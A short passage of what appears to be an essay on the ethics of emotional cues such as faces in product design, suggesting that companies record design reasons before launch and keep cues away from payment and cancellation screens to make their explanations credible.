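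Because accurate and exploitative designs can look the same on the screen, the company should record before launch what experts thought of the system, how users perceived it with and without the cue, and why one version was chosen over another. Records made at the time are more convincing than an explanation written after a regulator inquires. They would also show whether the company cared about revealing reasons to users, which is the central question in Klenk's account. The company would have to review the design as the evidence changed, since a face that was consistent with the science in 2026 might be misleading by 2030.

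A company's explanation for an emotional cue is harder to believe when the company profits from the cue, even though profit does not make the cue false. This applies whether the design raises or lowers users' emotions. To make its explanation more credible, the company could keep the cue away from payment pages, cancellation screens and goodbyes, and let people whose pay does not depend on user retention decide whether to continue using it. A choice that cost the company money would be especially persuasive, such as keeping a strange face after tests showed that customers would pay more for a pretty one.
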